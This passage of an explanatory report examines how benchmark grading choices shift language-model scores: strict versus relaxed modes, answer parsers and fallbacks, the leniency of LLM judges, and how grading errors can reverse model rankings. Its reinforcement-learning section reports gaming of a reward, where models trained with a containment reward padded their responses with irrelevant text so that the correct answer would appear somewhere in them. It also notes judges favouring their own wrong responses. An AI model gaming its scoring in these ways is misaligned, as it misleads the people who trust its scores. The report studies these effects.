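The same study found a second reversal. Perplexity, a commercial search assistant, beat a version of GPT-3.5 that used the researchers' own search method by 66.2% to 62.0% in relaxed mode, but lost by 52.2% to 56.0% in strict mode. Disclaimers are a less likely explanation here because both systems could look up current facts. On questions whose answers never change, Perplexity's score fell about 11 points from relaxed to strict mode and the other system's fell about 5, which suggests that Perplexity added more false details. Vu and colleagues also attribute its drop to hallucination, meaning fluent but false claims.

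They tested the effect of length more directly by making the example answers they gave GPT-4 more verbose. Its relaxed score stayed at 77.8%, while its strict score fell from 75.6% to 73.0%. The gap between the two scores also widened for the largest version of Google's PaLM when it was made to reason step by step. Compared with giving it plain example answers, this raised its relaxed score from 20.2% to 22.8% but cut its strict score from 20.0% to 15.4%.

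Ryu, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, report both modes for several decoding methods, which are procedures for choosing each next word. Greedy decoding takes the most probable word, and beam search keeps several possible continuations until the end. The other methods below adjust the choice using signals from inside the model. DESCAPE is the researchers' own method. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta:

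| Method | Relaxed | Strict |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search | 33.8% | 28.8% |
| DESCAPE | 33.2% | 29.2% |
| Greedy | 33.0% | 30.0% |
| ActLCD | 32.2% | 31.0% |
| SLED | 27.5% | 15.7% |
| END | 13.0% | 13.8% |

The top four methods finish in the opposite order in strict mode, but they are within 2.2 points of each other in both modes, and the grading is noisy. END scores higher in strict mode than in relaxed mode, which would be impossible with consistent grading because any response that passes strict mode should also pass relaxed mode. The LLM judge Ryu and colleagues used must have passed some of END's responses in strict mode and failed them in relaxed mode.

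The effect is larger for SLED, which trails greedy decoding by 5.5 points in relaxed mode and 14.3 in strict mode. Reporting only the relaxed scores would understate how much worse its responses were.

A judge that grades the strict and relaxed modes separately can give contradictory verdicts, but Vu and colleagues found that separate prompts worked better than a combined one. *CMASS* (2026), a set of tests for AI search agents, uses a single call instead. Its judge matches the response to the reference answers once and gives both verdicts, and a program checks that each verdict is consistent with the matches.

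### The case for each mode

Relaxed mode better measures whether a model knows the fact in question. For example, a false remark about a junior series has no bearing on whether a model can name the Formula 1 champion. A terse model and a talkative one with the same knowledge get the same score. Relaxed grading is also easier to do well, because the grader usually needs only the fact in the reference.

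Strict mode is the better measure of whether a reader can rely on the whole reply. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (Huang, 2026) gives the example of an answer that correctly names the head of an institution but adds a fabricated date of appointment. Relaxed mode gives this answer full credit, even though a reader who copies both claims into a document cannot tell which is false.

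Strict mode penalises length. Suppose each added claim has a 98% chance of being true, independently of the others. If the main answer is correct, a response with one added claim passes 98% of the time, but a response with ten passes only 82% of the time, even though it is just as accurate per claim and gives the reader more information. On FreshQA, Codex, an older OpenAI model that gave short answers, scored 25.6% in relaxed mode and 25.0% in strict mode. It trailed GPT-4 by almost 21 points in relaxed mode and by less than four in strict mode.

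Scoring the share of claims that are true would remove this penalty. But Huang points out that a model can raise that share by leaving out difficult statements, which leaves the reader with less information.

Strict grading also requires facts that the reference doesn't contain. To fail the Verstappen response, a grader has to know who won the 2014 European Formula Three Championship. Vu and colleagues gave their automatic grader search results about each question, but this didn't improve its agreement with human raters.

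Publishing both scores is better than choosing one. Vu and colleagues treat the difference between them as a measure of hallucination, but it also includes outdated-knowledge disclaimers and badly formed responses. For example, stray formatting markers in PaLM's output caused some of its drop in score. Counting false claims, disclaimers and badly formed responses separately would be more informative.

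### Committing to one answer

SimpleQA's original instructions are somewhat unclear about whether a correct response can include a false aside. Their definition of a correct response allows one if it doesn't contradict the reference answer. But they permit hedging only if the response "contains no incorrect information", which seems to rule out such an aside.

Haas and colleagues removed this ambiguity in SimpleQA Verified. Their judge grades only the part of a response that directly answers the question and ignores other text, including corrections to the question, unless that text contradicts the reference. The Verstappen response would pass, so the revised benchmark is close to FreshQA's relaxed mode. However, *AgentGym2* (2026), a benchmark for AI agents, still uses the older wording in its judge's prompt for search questions.

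Haas and colleagues also added a rule for responses with several candidates. A model may discuss more than one possible answer if it eventually commits to one, and the judge then grades that one. If it never commits, the response counts as not attempted. Their examples use the question about the names of Obama's children:

- "Malia, Sasha, and Susan" is incorrect, because it claims a third child.
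- A response that offers three different pairs of names, one of them right, and can't say which is correct counts as not attempted.
- A response that tentatively suggests "Betsy and Olivia" is incorrect, because the hedge doesn't cancel the commitment to a wrong answer.

Under this rule, a model gains nothing by listing several guesses without committing to one, because the list gets the same label as "I don't know". The list is still penalized less than a wrong guess.

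Whether an answer joins its candidates with "and" or "or" can therefore matter. *DeepSearchQA* (Gupta, Chatterjee and colleagues, 2026), which introduces a benchmark for research agents, gives two examples of hedging. Asked who won the 1994 World Cup, an agent answers "Brazil and Italy", naming the winner and the runner-up. Asked for the capital of Australia, it answers "Canberra or Sydney". Both fail in DeepSearchQA, because the agent must choose one answer when a question has only one. Under the SimpleQA Verified rules, the first would probably be graded incorrect, since it claims that Italy won, and the second not attempted.

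### Questions that ask for a list

Many DeepSearchQA questions require a list of several correct answers. Gupta and colleagues score these lists with an F1 that counts items instead of words. If the reference list has *g* items and the agent gives *n*, of which *k* are correct, F1 is 2*k* ÷ (*n* + *g*). An agent that finds all four correct items and adds four wrong ones has perfect recall but scores 0.67.

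Gupta and colleagues describe this as a strict penalty for guessing, but some guessing still pays. Suppose the agent considers adding one more item that has probability *q* of being correct. The expected score becomes 2(*k* + *q*) ÷ (*n* + *g* + 1), which is higher than before if

*q* > *k* ÷ (*n* + *g*)

Adding an item to the list raises F1 on average if the item's chance of being correct is more than half the current F1. An agent that has found six of ten items and made no mistakes has an F1 of 0.75, so it gains by adding any item with more than a 37.5% chance of being correct. The threshold is lower for an agent with a worse list, so that agent benefits from including less likely guesses. SimpleQA's F-score encourages guessing in the same way.

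*CMASS* is much harsher. Any incorrect addition fails the response in both of its modes, so a response with ten correct items and one wrong one scores zero, compared with 0.95 under F1. The only difference between the modes is that strict mode requires every reference answer and relaxed mode requires at least one. FreshQA uses the same mode names, but its relaxed mode tolerates false additions.

### How containment rewards lists of guesses

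Under containment, an extra guess can raise the score but can't lower it, because the grader ignores wrong answers in the response. Suppose a model asked for the capital of Australia assigns a 40% probability to "Canberra", 25% to "Sydney" and 15% to "Melbourne". The table shows its expected score if it names one, two or three cities, separated by commas.

| Response | Containment | Token F1 | Must commit to one answer |
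|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Canberra, Sydney | 0.65 | 0.43 | 0 |
| Canberra, Sydney, Melbourne | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0 |

The model can double its containment score by naming two cities instead of one, even when it has no more information about which one is correct. Token F1 removes most of this benefit because each wrong city lowers precision, but naming two cities still scores slightly better than naming one. Only the rule that requires a single answer removes the incentive to name both.

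In reinforcement learning, a program scores a model's answers and the model learns to produce answers that score well, so it can adapt to the scoring rule. *R1-Searcher* (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions with a search tool, using three scoring rules in separate runs. With containment as the reward, the model often wrote long responses that included the correct answer along with irrelevant information.

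On HotpotQA, a benchmark of questions that require several facts, the model trained on containment scored 65.0% by containment and 53.4% by exact match. The model trained on token F1 scored 65.4% and 58.0%, so it found about as many answers and gave more of them without extra text. Training on exact match, a very strict reward, led to worse results. Averaged over three benchmarks, that model scored 39.7% by containment, compared with 59.5% and 60.6% for the other two.

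*ZeroSearch* (2025) reports the same behaviour under a reward it calls exact match. The model wrote excessively long responses, which were more likely to include the right answer. True exact match would give such responses no credit, so the reward probably checked whether the response contained the right answer. The researchers replaced it with token F1.

An LLM judge can create the same incentive if its instructions list only things to look for. Researchers often use a *rubric*, a list of points that a good response should include, to train models on longer answers. The usual reward is the share of points covered, weighted by importance. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) observes that a response can score highly even if much of its content is poor, because the formula doesn't penalize poor content. It proposes splitting the response into units, measuring the share that are good (precision), and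 combining precision with coverage in a weighted harmonic mean.

### What chatter does to programs that extract answers

Extra text also causes trouble before grading begins, when a program has to find the answer in the response. Exact match is the most fragile rule. When Ryu and colleagues told three models to reply with only the name or short phrase, exact-match scores on two trivia benchmarks rose by 5.5 to 21 percentage points, although the average response shrank by at most seven tokens.

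Extra text can also affect scores on multiple-choice questions. If a model writes a sentence instead of a single letter, the scoring program has to identify which option it chose. Hasan and Lwowski (2026) examined the official scoring programs of eight multimodal benchmarks, which ask questions about images, in *Same Outputs, Different Scores*. Each program has a *parser*, which searches the response for an option. Most also have a *fallback*, which picks an option if the parser finds none.

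| What happens if the parser finds no answer | Benchmarks |
|---|---|
| The program picks the option with the most similar spelling | MMAD, OmniMedVQA, PMC-VQA |
| It picks an option at random | MMMU, ScienceQA |
| It records "yes" | POPE |
| A language model extracts the answer, then the program picks the most similar option | MathVista |
| It marks the response wrong | MathVision |

The MMAD benchmark tests models on industrial inspection. One question asks whether a part is defective, with the options "Yes" and "No", and a model replied "The object is a nail." The grading program compares the reply with each option letter by letter and picks the closest, with no minimum similarity, so it matches even an unrelated sentence to an option. It matched this reply to "Yes", and the model got credit without answering the question.

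Hasan and Lwowski measured the effect by storing five open models' responses to MMAD's 1,670 questions and scoring the same responses under different fallbacks.

| Model | Responses without a clear letter | Score with closest option | Score if marked wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pixtral-12B | 29% | 65.6% | 44.4% |
| Llama-3.2-11B | 37% | 74.1% | 52.2% |

The fallback changed these two scores by 21 and 22 points. The other three models gave clean letters, and their scores didn't change. The two models failed to do so even though MMAD's prompt tells them to answer with the option's letter. Pixtral once replied, "Here's the option's letter from the choices directly." With four times the output limit, the gaps were still 18 and 17 points, so running out of space doesn't fully explain them.

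The size of the shift depends on the fallback as well as the model. On MMMU, Gemma 4 failed to give a clear option on 27% of questions, nearly as often as Pixtral on MMAD, but its score changed by only 4 points. A fallback that picks randomly among several options is usually wrong, so it adds little to the score. On a yes-or-no test, a fallback that picks the closest spelling tends to favour one option, which raises the score a lot if that option is usually correct.

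### Why marking unreadable answers wrong also errs

Giving no credit when the parser finds no letter would avoid false credit but reject some correct answers. To test this rule, two people read a sample of the MMAD responses without seeing the correct answers and recorded which option, if any, the model had chosen. Among 110 responses without a clear letter, the models had chosen an option in only 23%. The closest-option rule marked 72% of the 110 correct. Marking them all wrong would have rejected the 17% that gave the correct answer in words, such as "No."

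Strict parsing caused large errors on ScienceQA. The benchmark's parser accepts only the exact form "The answer is B.", while the models usually wrote "The answer is (B)." The parser couldn't read 507 of Llama's answers, 460 of which had the letter in brackets. The official program then picked an option at random for each unreadable answer, which gave Llama a score of 44.8%. Llama scored 74.3% when the researchers accepted both forms and marked the remaining unreadable answers wrong.

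A fallback can also replace an answer that the parser has read correctly. The official program for PMC-VQA, a medical benchmark, compares every response with the options by spelling, even after its parser has found a letter. On 153 of 600 questions, this replaced a correct answer from Llama with a different option. Llama scored 19 points lower than it would have if the program had simply used the letters, though Pixtral scored higher.

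Another method, which avoids parsing by comparing the probabilities that the model gives to each option letter, also failed. On OmniMedVQA, a second medical benchmark, Llama gave "A" the highest probability on 459 of 600 questions, although "A" was correct only 29% of the time. Llama scored 40.3% with this method and 56.5% under the closest-option rule.

Better answer extraction reduced unearned credit the most. MathVista uses a language model to extract the answer from each response, and its program picks the closest option as a fallback. This fallback added 0.9 points of unearned credit, but would have added 10 if the program had used the raw responses directly.

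### Reasoning models and unannounced changes

Even when a model always gives a letter, its score can depend on which letter the parser keeps. Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking writes out its reasoning before it answers, and on MMAD it often repeats the list of options, which leaves several letters in the response. The model scores 78.4% if the parser keeps the last letter and 68.9% on the same responses if it keeps the first. The last letter is the right choice here, since it matched the model's stated answer in all 1,666 responses where the researchers could compare them.

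Of the thirteen scoring scripts in MMAD's published code, eleven keep the last letter and two keep the first. The MMAD paper doesn't mention the difference. It didn't change the scores of the models the benchmark's builders wrote the scripts for, because those models gave only one letter.

MMMU's parser also changed between versions, though neither paper reports it. The original parser searches the whole response, while the one for the later MMMU-Pro searches only the text after the last "Answer:". Using a shared toolkit doesn't necessarily help. VLMEvalKit, which runs a public leaderboard of multimodal models, also picks a random option when it can't extract an answer.

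Hasan and Lwowski recommend that benchmarks publish how often the answer comes from the fallback, along with scores under at least two rules. They tested only open models small enough to run on a single graphics card, and larger models may follow the requested format more reliably. Changing the fallback alone didn't clearly affect the ranking of the five models, but changing ScienceQA's parser to accept letters in brackets moved Llama from last place to fourth.

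## What makes an LLM judge strict or lenient

A parser's rules are visible in its code, but an LLM judge's strictness depends on the model, the instructions and examples in the prompt, and the reference answer or rubric. Two models with the same instructions can grade the same response differently. The judge may also grade against the answer it would have produced itself, even when the reference differs.

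### Sixty judges and 600 responses

Vaugrante and Hagendorff built 60 judges by combining ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort, which controls how much a model reasons before it answers. Every judge marked the same 600 responses by Gemini 3.1 Pro to questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a benchmark of very hard academic questions. The shortest prompt contained little more than the task. The middle one added detail and four examples, and the longest had a list of principles, a step-by-step procedure and 14 examples.

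The judges were right 96.5% of the time on average, and the prompt barely changed that figure. But it did change the kind of mistakes they made. The share of errors that were lenient fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest.

These percentages are shares of the errors, not error rates, so the change in the score has to be calculated from the counts. Twenty judges gave a total of 12,000 verdicts with each prompt. With the shortest prompt they made 406 errors, about 330 lenient and 76 strict. A lenient error marks a wrong answer as correct and a strict error does the reverse, so reported accuracy was too high by (330 − 76) ÷ 12,000, or 2.1 percentage points.

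| Prompt | Errors | Share lenient | Lenient errors | Strict errors | Effect on reported accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 406 | 81.3% | 330 | 76 | +2.1 points |
| Middle | 386 | 73.3% | 283 | 103 | +1.5 points |
| Longest | 475 | 52.4% | 249 | 226 | +0.2 points |

The longest prompt produced the most errors, but its average score was the most accurate because its lenient and strict errors nearly cancelled out. The share of lenient errors also depends on the responses. A judge has more chances to make lenient errors when most responses are wrong, so the same judge could look more lenient on a hard benchmark than on an easy one.

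When at least 90% of the 60 judges agreed on a response, the researchers took the majority verdict as the true label. This settled 553 of the 600 responses, and they labelled the other 47 by hand. A mistake that nearly all the judges shared would count as a correct verdict, so the 96.5% may be too high. The 47 hand-labelled responses account for 1,004 of the 1,267 errors, so the leniency figures depend heavily on a few dozen difficult decisions.

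Reasoning effort made no clear difference. The judges made 623 errors at the default setting and 644 at the low one, with similar shares of lenient errors.

### Differences between judge models

The choice of model affected the score more than the prompt did. Each model gave 3,600 verdicts across the three prompts and two effort levels.

| Judge model | Lenient errors | Strict errors | Effect on reported accuracy |
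|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 208 | 6 | +5.6 points |
| GLM-5.3 | 105 | 16 | +2.5 points |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 105 | 28 | +2.1 points |
| Kimi K3 | 71 | 21 | +1.4 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 75 | 33 | +1.2 points |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 66 | 39 | +0.8 points |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78 | 55 | +0.6 points |
| gpt-oss 120b | 32 | 42 | −0.3 points |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 57 | 72 | −0.4 points |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65 | 93 | −0.8 points |

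Gemini 3.7 Flash would score these responses 6.4 points higher than GPT-5.6 Terra would. The gap grows to 8.8 points if the prompts differ too. Gemini with the shortest prompt scores the responses 6.0 points too high, and Terra with the longest scores them 2.8 points too low.

GPT-5.5 made only five errors on the responses where nearly all the judges agreed, and all five were strict. Over all 600 responses, however, 69% of its errors were lenient.

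Gemini may have been lenient partly because another Google model wrote the responses. Vaugrante and Hagendorff raise this possibility but couldn't test it, because they had no responses from other companies' models. *No Free Labels* (Krumdick, Lovering and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence of a related bias. Financial professionals checked the verdicts of five LLM judges and found that, on average, the judges accepted a larger share of their own wrong responses than of wrong responses they hadn't written.

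Judges also differ in strictness on other kinds of task. *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee et al., 2026) compared five judges with native speakers of Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic. The native speakers wrote rubrics that took marks off for each error they had found in a response, so a judge that overlooked errors scored the response too high. On average, four judges scored responses 2.0 to 6.6 percentage points higher than the native speakers did, and GPT-5.4 scored them 1.1 points lower. The human baseline is uncertain because only one person graded each response and the Egyptian and Iraqi graders may have had different standards.

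### Leniency in 2024

Researchers noticed early that judges tend to accept answers they are unsure about. Thakur, Choudhary and colleagues (2024), in *Judging the Judges*, compared LLM judges with people on 400 trivia questions. They described each judge with two numbers. With probability *P*c the judge gives the right verdict, and otherwise it guesses, marking the response correct with probability *P*₊. In the terms used here,

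- sensitivity = *P*c + (1 − *P*c) × *P*₊
- specificity = *P*c + (1 − *P*c) × (1 − *P*₊)

GPT-4 had a *P*c of 0.87 and a *P*₊ of 0.69, which gives a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 91%. Llama-3 70B had the same *P*c but a *P*₊ of 0.90, which gives a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 88%. Most judges had a *P*₊ well above 0.5, but JudgeLM, a small model trained specifically for judging, had a *P*₊ of 0.19.

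The judges' errors were concentrated in answers with too little detail, rather than random as the formula assumes. Thakur and colleagues sorted the wrong answers of one weak model, Llama-2 7B, by type. GPT-4 rejected 98.3% of the answers that named the wrong person or thing but only 33.9% of the under-specified ones, and Llama-3 70B rejected 96.6% and 23.3%. In one of their examples, the question asks for five Tudor monarchs, and the answer "Henry VII, Henry VIII, Edward, Mary, and Elizabeth" counts as wrong because it leaves out three of the numbers. Many quizmasters would accept that answer, so some of this leniency may be a reasonable disagreement about detail. The vague answers that GPT-4o-mini accepted in the LoCoMo audit are much harder to defend.

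LLM judges are too strict on some tests. In the FactForm study, the judges that saw only the references wrongly rejected more answers than they wrongly accepted, largely because the references were incomplete.

### Telling a judge to be "strict" or "lenient"

A researcher who wants harsher grading can ask an LLM judge for it. Habibullah, Alshoibi and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Where LLM Graders Succeed and Break*, using two university exams that pairs of people had already marked. The first was a computer vision exam with 570 students and 35 marks. Each judge received the question, a rubric, a reference solution and the student's code.

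The researchers measured a judge's error as the average distance, in marks, between its total for a student and the average of the two human totals. The two humans differed by 2.61 marks on average. These exams give partial credit, so an error of two marks can't be read as two percentage points of benchmark accuracy.

The default prompt already described the judge as "a strict but fair teaching assistant". The harsher version called it "HARSH" and added a rule to award the minimum defensible score for work that was incomplete, buggy or off the rubric. It also added the rule "Never give partial credit if the task does not run correctly."

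With the harsher prompt, 14 of 17 open models were off by an average of 8 marks or more, the threshold the researchers set for a collapse in grading. Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral Small 24B gave students an average of zero. The leading closed models graded more harshly but stayed below that threshold. GPT-5.5's average error rose from 2.43 to 4.43 marks, Claude Opus 5's from 3.54 to 5.17, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 1.86 to 2.75.

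Changing the adjective in the prompt while keeping the two rules moved the error by only about one or two marks, in no consistent direction. Mistral Small still failed to grade when the prompt called it "FAIR". In a separate test on three models, the word "HARSH" without the rules changed the error by less than two marks, while both rules together pushed it above 20. The second rule, which contradicts a rubric that awards marks for partly working code, alone made two of the three models stop grading.

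Most question-answering benchmarks give no partial credit, so this rule would do less damage there. But on those benchmarks too, a concrete rule about what to reject probably affects a judge more than a word like "strict" or "lenient" does, and a rule that seems minor to the person who adds it can probably still change the scores a great deal.

The same prompt had mixed effects on the second exam, a machine learning exam with 1,038 students and about 65 marks. Ten of the 17 open models got worse and seven got better. With the default prompt, 15 of the 17 had given too many marks, and the added harshness partly corrected this for some of them.

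A "lenient" prompt can move a judge's marks closer to human marks or further from them. GPT-5.4 gave too few marks on the first exam, and the lenient prompt cut its average error from 4.69 to 2.69. On the second exam, the same prompt raised its error from 4.30 to 8.30, almost all of it from giving too many marks. So a prompt that reduces a judge's error on one test may only be offsetting a bias that the judge doesn't have on the next.

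### What the reference and rubric contribute

Lin (2026), in *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence*, removed parts of the scoring standard given to judges to see how their marks changed. The full rubric contained the official answer, where one existed, and criteria with a mark for each level of performance. Six judges (GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, each at three levels of reasoning effort) marked the same answers to 12 questions from Taiwanese national exams under each condition.

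Removing the criteria but keeping the official answer barely changed the results. Scores rose by 1.6% of full marks, and reliability went from 0.880 to 0.888. Reliability is the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between answers rather than between judges. When the official answer was also removed, scores rose by 7.4% of full marks and reliability fell to 0.628.

The judges could still grade well without the official answer when they could work it out themselves. On a mathematics question, they separated good answers from bad ones as well as before. On questions where an answer could only be checked against the official one, the spread in scores between answers shrank to about a third. Judges seem to grade leniently when they can't tell whether an answer is right.

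No human marked these answers, so the study can't show which set of scores was more accurate. The judges also marked the official answers as if a student had written them. The official answers averaged 95.7% of full marks without the key, slightly less than with it, which is weak evidence that removing the key made the grading worse.

Habibullah and colleagues found something similar with Gemini Flash-Lite, a cheap Google model. On average, it gave students 1.8 marks too few when it had the reference solution and 3.3 marks too many when it didn't. Removing the grading guidelines or the breakdown of marks changed its error by at most 0.12 marks.

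In a single round of marking, the six judges in Lin's study gave average scores ranging from 86.2% to 88.9% of full marks, and Claude Opus 5 at low effort, which Lin tested separately, gave 84.5%. Benchmarks often rank models on smaller differences than these. Lin concludes that judges are close to interchangeable when they have a rubric, because the identity of the judge explained only 0.2% of the variation in scores. But the answers differed so much in quality that even a sizeable gap between judges makes up a tiny part of the total variation.

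A wrong reference answer makes judges too strict, the opposite of the effect of a missing one. Krumdick and colleagues gave judges expert-written reference answers to finance and reasoning questions, and also versions edited to be wrong. With the wrong versions, the judges accepted few wrong responses but rejected many correct ones. On questions that GPT-4o could answer, the judges' average agreement with experts (Cohen's kappa) was 0.69 with a correct reference, 0.46 with none, and 0.21 with a wrong one. A reference copied from an unrelated question lowered agreement less, to 0.50, presumably because the judges could see it was irrelevant.

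Correct references helped most when the judge didn't know the answer. On questions GPT-4o had got wrong, its agreement with the experts rose from 0.16 without a reference to 0.81 with one. But reference answers can be wrong in practice. The researchers checked 40 that GPT-4 had written for MT-Bench, a well-known chat benchmark, and found that 15 were incorrect or reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.

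### When a judge disagrees with the reference

A judge can also ignore its reference answer. *Judging Against the Reference* tested thirteen judges on four benchmarks with replaced reference answers, using SimpleQA's grading prompt. Some replacements were random answers of the same type, while others were plausible, such as "glaciers" for "volcanoes" in a question about what Iceland is made of.

The table gives results for random replacements on SciQ, a benchmark of science questions. A judge that always followed the reference would have 0% in both columns.

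| Judge | Rejected responses that matched the replacement | Accepted responses with the original answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 86.0% | 14.5% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 69.7% | 57.9% |
| Qwen-2.5-72B | 52.9% | 76.9% |
| GPT-5 | 1.2% | 8.2% |

GPT-4o became strict when the reference conflicted with its own knowledge. It rejected most responses, whether they gave the original answer or the reference's answer, as if a response had to agree with both. Qwen-2.5-72B was lenient by the reference's standard, mostly accepting the original answer although the reference contradicted it. GPT-5 nearly always followed the reference. Size alone doesn't explain the difference, since some larger judges did worse than smaller ones from the same family.

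The judges could compare two answers, but they made errors when the reference conflicted with their own answer to the question. When the reference was a wrong answer that the judge itself had given, accuracy barely dropped. In one example, the question asked for Mowgli's main enemy in *The Jungle Book*, and the replacement reference was the actor Bing Russell. The response also named Russell, but the judge rejected the reference, gave Shere Khan as the correct answer, and marked the response incorrect.

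With random replacements on SciQ, explicitly telling GPT-4o to rely only on the reference reduced its drop in accuracy from 48.7 points to 34.1. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 66.2 points, though with plausible replacements the same request made the drop slightly smaller.

Few real references are as absurd as Bing Russell, so these rates are weak evidence of how often judges override references in practice. An outdated reference is a more realistic case. The judges followed replaced references more closely on questions whose answers change quickly, probably because they were less confident about the answers to those questions.

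A judge can also reach the right verdict by overriding a bad reference. Krumdick and colleagues saw judges notice that a reference was wrong and accept a correct response anyway. But strictness then depends on what the judge knows. If a reference still gives China as the most populous country, one judge may accept "India" and another reject it, and readers can't tell from the published score which happened.

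### Do longer instructions improve grading?

In the 60-judge comparison, going from the shortest prompt to the longest removed 81 lenient errors but added 150 strict ones. On those totals, the longer prompt mostly made the judges stricter and made grading slightly worse. If it had mainly helped them tell right answers from wrong ones, both kinds of error would have fallen.

Two models account for most of the increase in errors. DeepSeek V4 Pro went from 4 strict errors to 54 and GPT-5.6 Terra from 9 to 56, and neither made fewer lenient errors in return. The other eight models also made more strict errors, but their lenient errors fell by more, so their combined total dropped from 352 to 321.

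The longest prompt also changed what counted as correct. Under it, the judge had to check the reasoning and fail the whole response for one critical error, even if the final answer looked plausible. A judge that followed this rule might reject a response with the right answer but a faulty derivation. If nearly all the other judges accepted that response, the study would record the rejection as a strict error, even though the judge had followed its prompt.

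The labels give some support to this explanation. On the responses that the judges' consensus labelled, strict errors rose from 14 with the shortest prompt to 139 with the longest. On the 47 responses that people labelled, the longest prompt was more accurate, at 66.3% against 61.8%. This set is small and unusually difficult, but it's the only part of the data whose labels don't come from the judges. The experiment can't separate the effect of a longer prompt from the effect of a stricter definition of correctness.

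The middle prompt is a fairer test of added detail. It removed 47 lenient errors but added 27 strict ones, a net gain of 20 correct verdicts in 12,000, which is too few to establish an improvement. Thakur and colleagues found similar results in 2024 with four prompts of 45 to 301 tokens. With longer instructions, the three best judges agreed with people slightly more and the weaker ones agreed less, perhaps because the weaker ones couldn't follow so many instructions at once.

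General grading advice therefore seems to add little for a strong judge that already has a correct reference. Instructions are more useful when they cover cases the reference leaves open, such as how far off a number may be or whether a surname is enough. These rules also change how strict the judge is, but only for a stated kind of answer, so readers can see what changed.

Training on human marks worked better than rewording the prompt. Habibullah and colleagues fine-tuned five small open models on about 3,900 human-marked examples from their two exams. The trained models agreed with the human graders at least as well as another human grader would have, and after training, harsh prompts changed their average error by at most 0.32 marks. A version trained on only one of the exams also improved on the other. However, both were computer science exams that give credit for partly working code,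 so a judge of short factual answers would need its own training examples.

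## When lenient grading changes the order of models

Many people use a benchmark to learn which of two models is better, and care less about the exact scores. For them, a simple argument suggests that lenient grading does no harm:

1. A lenient grader helps every model equally.
2. Equal help leaves the order of the models unchanged.
3. Lenient grading is therefore harmless for ranking.

Lenient grading usually raises some models' scores more than others, and adding the same number to every score couldn't change their order. Even a grader with the same error rates for every model gives more unearned credit to the weaker ones, though that alone can't reverse a ranking. The order can reverse when the grader's error rates differ from model to model.

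### How grading errors enter the score

Let θ be a model's true accuracy, q₁ the grader's sensitivity and q₀ its specificity. The grader's "correct" verdicts come from two groups of responses:

- Correct responses are a share θ of the total. The grader accepts a fraction q₁ of them, which adds θq₁ to the score.
- Incorrect responses are a share 1 − θ. The grader accepts a fraction 1 − q₀ of them, which adds (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

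Reported accuracy *p* is the sum:

*p* = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

Collecting the terms that contain θ gives

*p* = *J*θ + (1 − q₀), where *J* = q₁ + q₀ − 1

*J* is Youden's index, a standard measure of how well a test separates two groups. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that accepts right and wrong answers at the same rate.

Suppose a grader has a sensitivity of .95 and a specificity of .80 for every model, so *J* is .75.

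| True accuracy | Reported accuracy | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 35.0% | +15.0 points |
| 40% | 50.0% | +10.0 points |
| 60% | 65.0% | +5.0 points |
| 90% | 87.5% | −2.5 points |

Weaker models gain more because they give more wrong answers that the grader can mistakenly accept. The model at 90% loses credit because the grader rejects more of its right answers than it accepts of its wrong ones. Lee and colleagues show that these errors raise scores when true accuracy is below (1 − q₀) ÷ (2 − q₀ − q₁), which is 80% here, and lower them when it is above.

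The term 1 − q₀ is the same for every model, so it cancels when one score is subtracted from another, and the reported gap is *J* times the true gap. If *J* is 0.75, a 20-point lead shrinks to 15, but the better model stays ahead as long as *J* is positive. If *J* were negative, the grader would accept wrong answers more often than right ones and the ranking would reverse.

Even when the order of two models stays the same, the smaller gap makes them harder to tell apart. The number of questions needed to detect a difference grows roughly as 1 ÷ *J*², so detecting the same difference with this grader takes about 1.8 times as many questions as with a perfect one.

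Real judges can be just as lopsided. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (Zhu, 2026) tested Claude Haiku 4.5 on checking 180 short science answers against ten-point checklists. Zhu had built the answers, so the right verdict on every point was known. The judge accepted 10.4% of the absent points and rejected only 0.1% of the present ones. At those rates, an answer with three of the ten points would gain about 0.7 of a point on average, and an answer with eight would gain 0.2. The judge's overall error rate, 4.72%, does not show how much more often it wrongly accepted points than wrongly rejected them.

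### A reversal with different error rates

Now suppose the grader is less good at spotting one model's mistakes. Model A has a true accuracy of .60 and Model B .57. The grader's sensitivity is .95 for both, but its specificity is .95 for A and .80 for B. On 2,000 questions, the expected verdicts are:

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Truly correct responses | 1,200 | 1,140 |
| Correct responses accepted | 1,140 | 1,083 |
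| Truly incorrect responses | 800 | 860 |
| Incorrect responses accepted | 40 | 172 |
| Total accepted | 1,180 | 1,255 |
| Reported accuracy | .590 | .6275 |

Model B scores almost four points higher, although its true accuracy is three points lower. A smaller gap in specificity would also reverse the order. With everything else unchanged, B scores higher once the grader's specificity for it drops below about .89.

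A model's bias is its reported accuracy minus its true accuracy, which equals lenient errors minus strict errors, divided by the total number of responses. It is −.01 for A and +.0575 for B. The order reverses because the difference between these biases, .0675, exceeds the true accuracy gap of .03. Even a small bias can reverse the order of two close models, but a bias that both models share doesn't change their ranking, however large it is.

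About 92% of the grader's verdicts in this example are correct, so high accuracy doesn't rule out a wrong ranking. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) cites theoretical work from 2025 with the same conclusion.

The order of models also depends on which questions the errors fall on. *There Is No Neutral Harness* (2026) distinguishes noise spread evenly over a benchmark from noise concentrated on the questions that separate two neighbouring models. The paper tested 12 models under 26 combinations of option order, prompt format and scoring method, and four of the models came first under at least one combination. Neighbouring models were tied on the questions that both answered stably. The experiment varied more than the scoring, so grading accounts for only part of this instability.

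### How writing style changes the error rates

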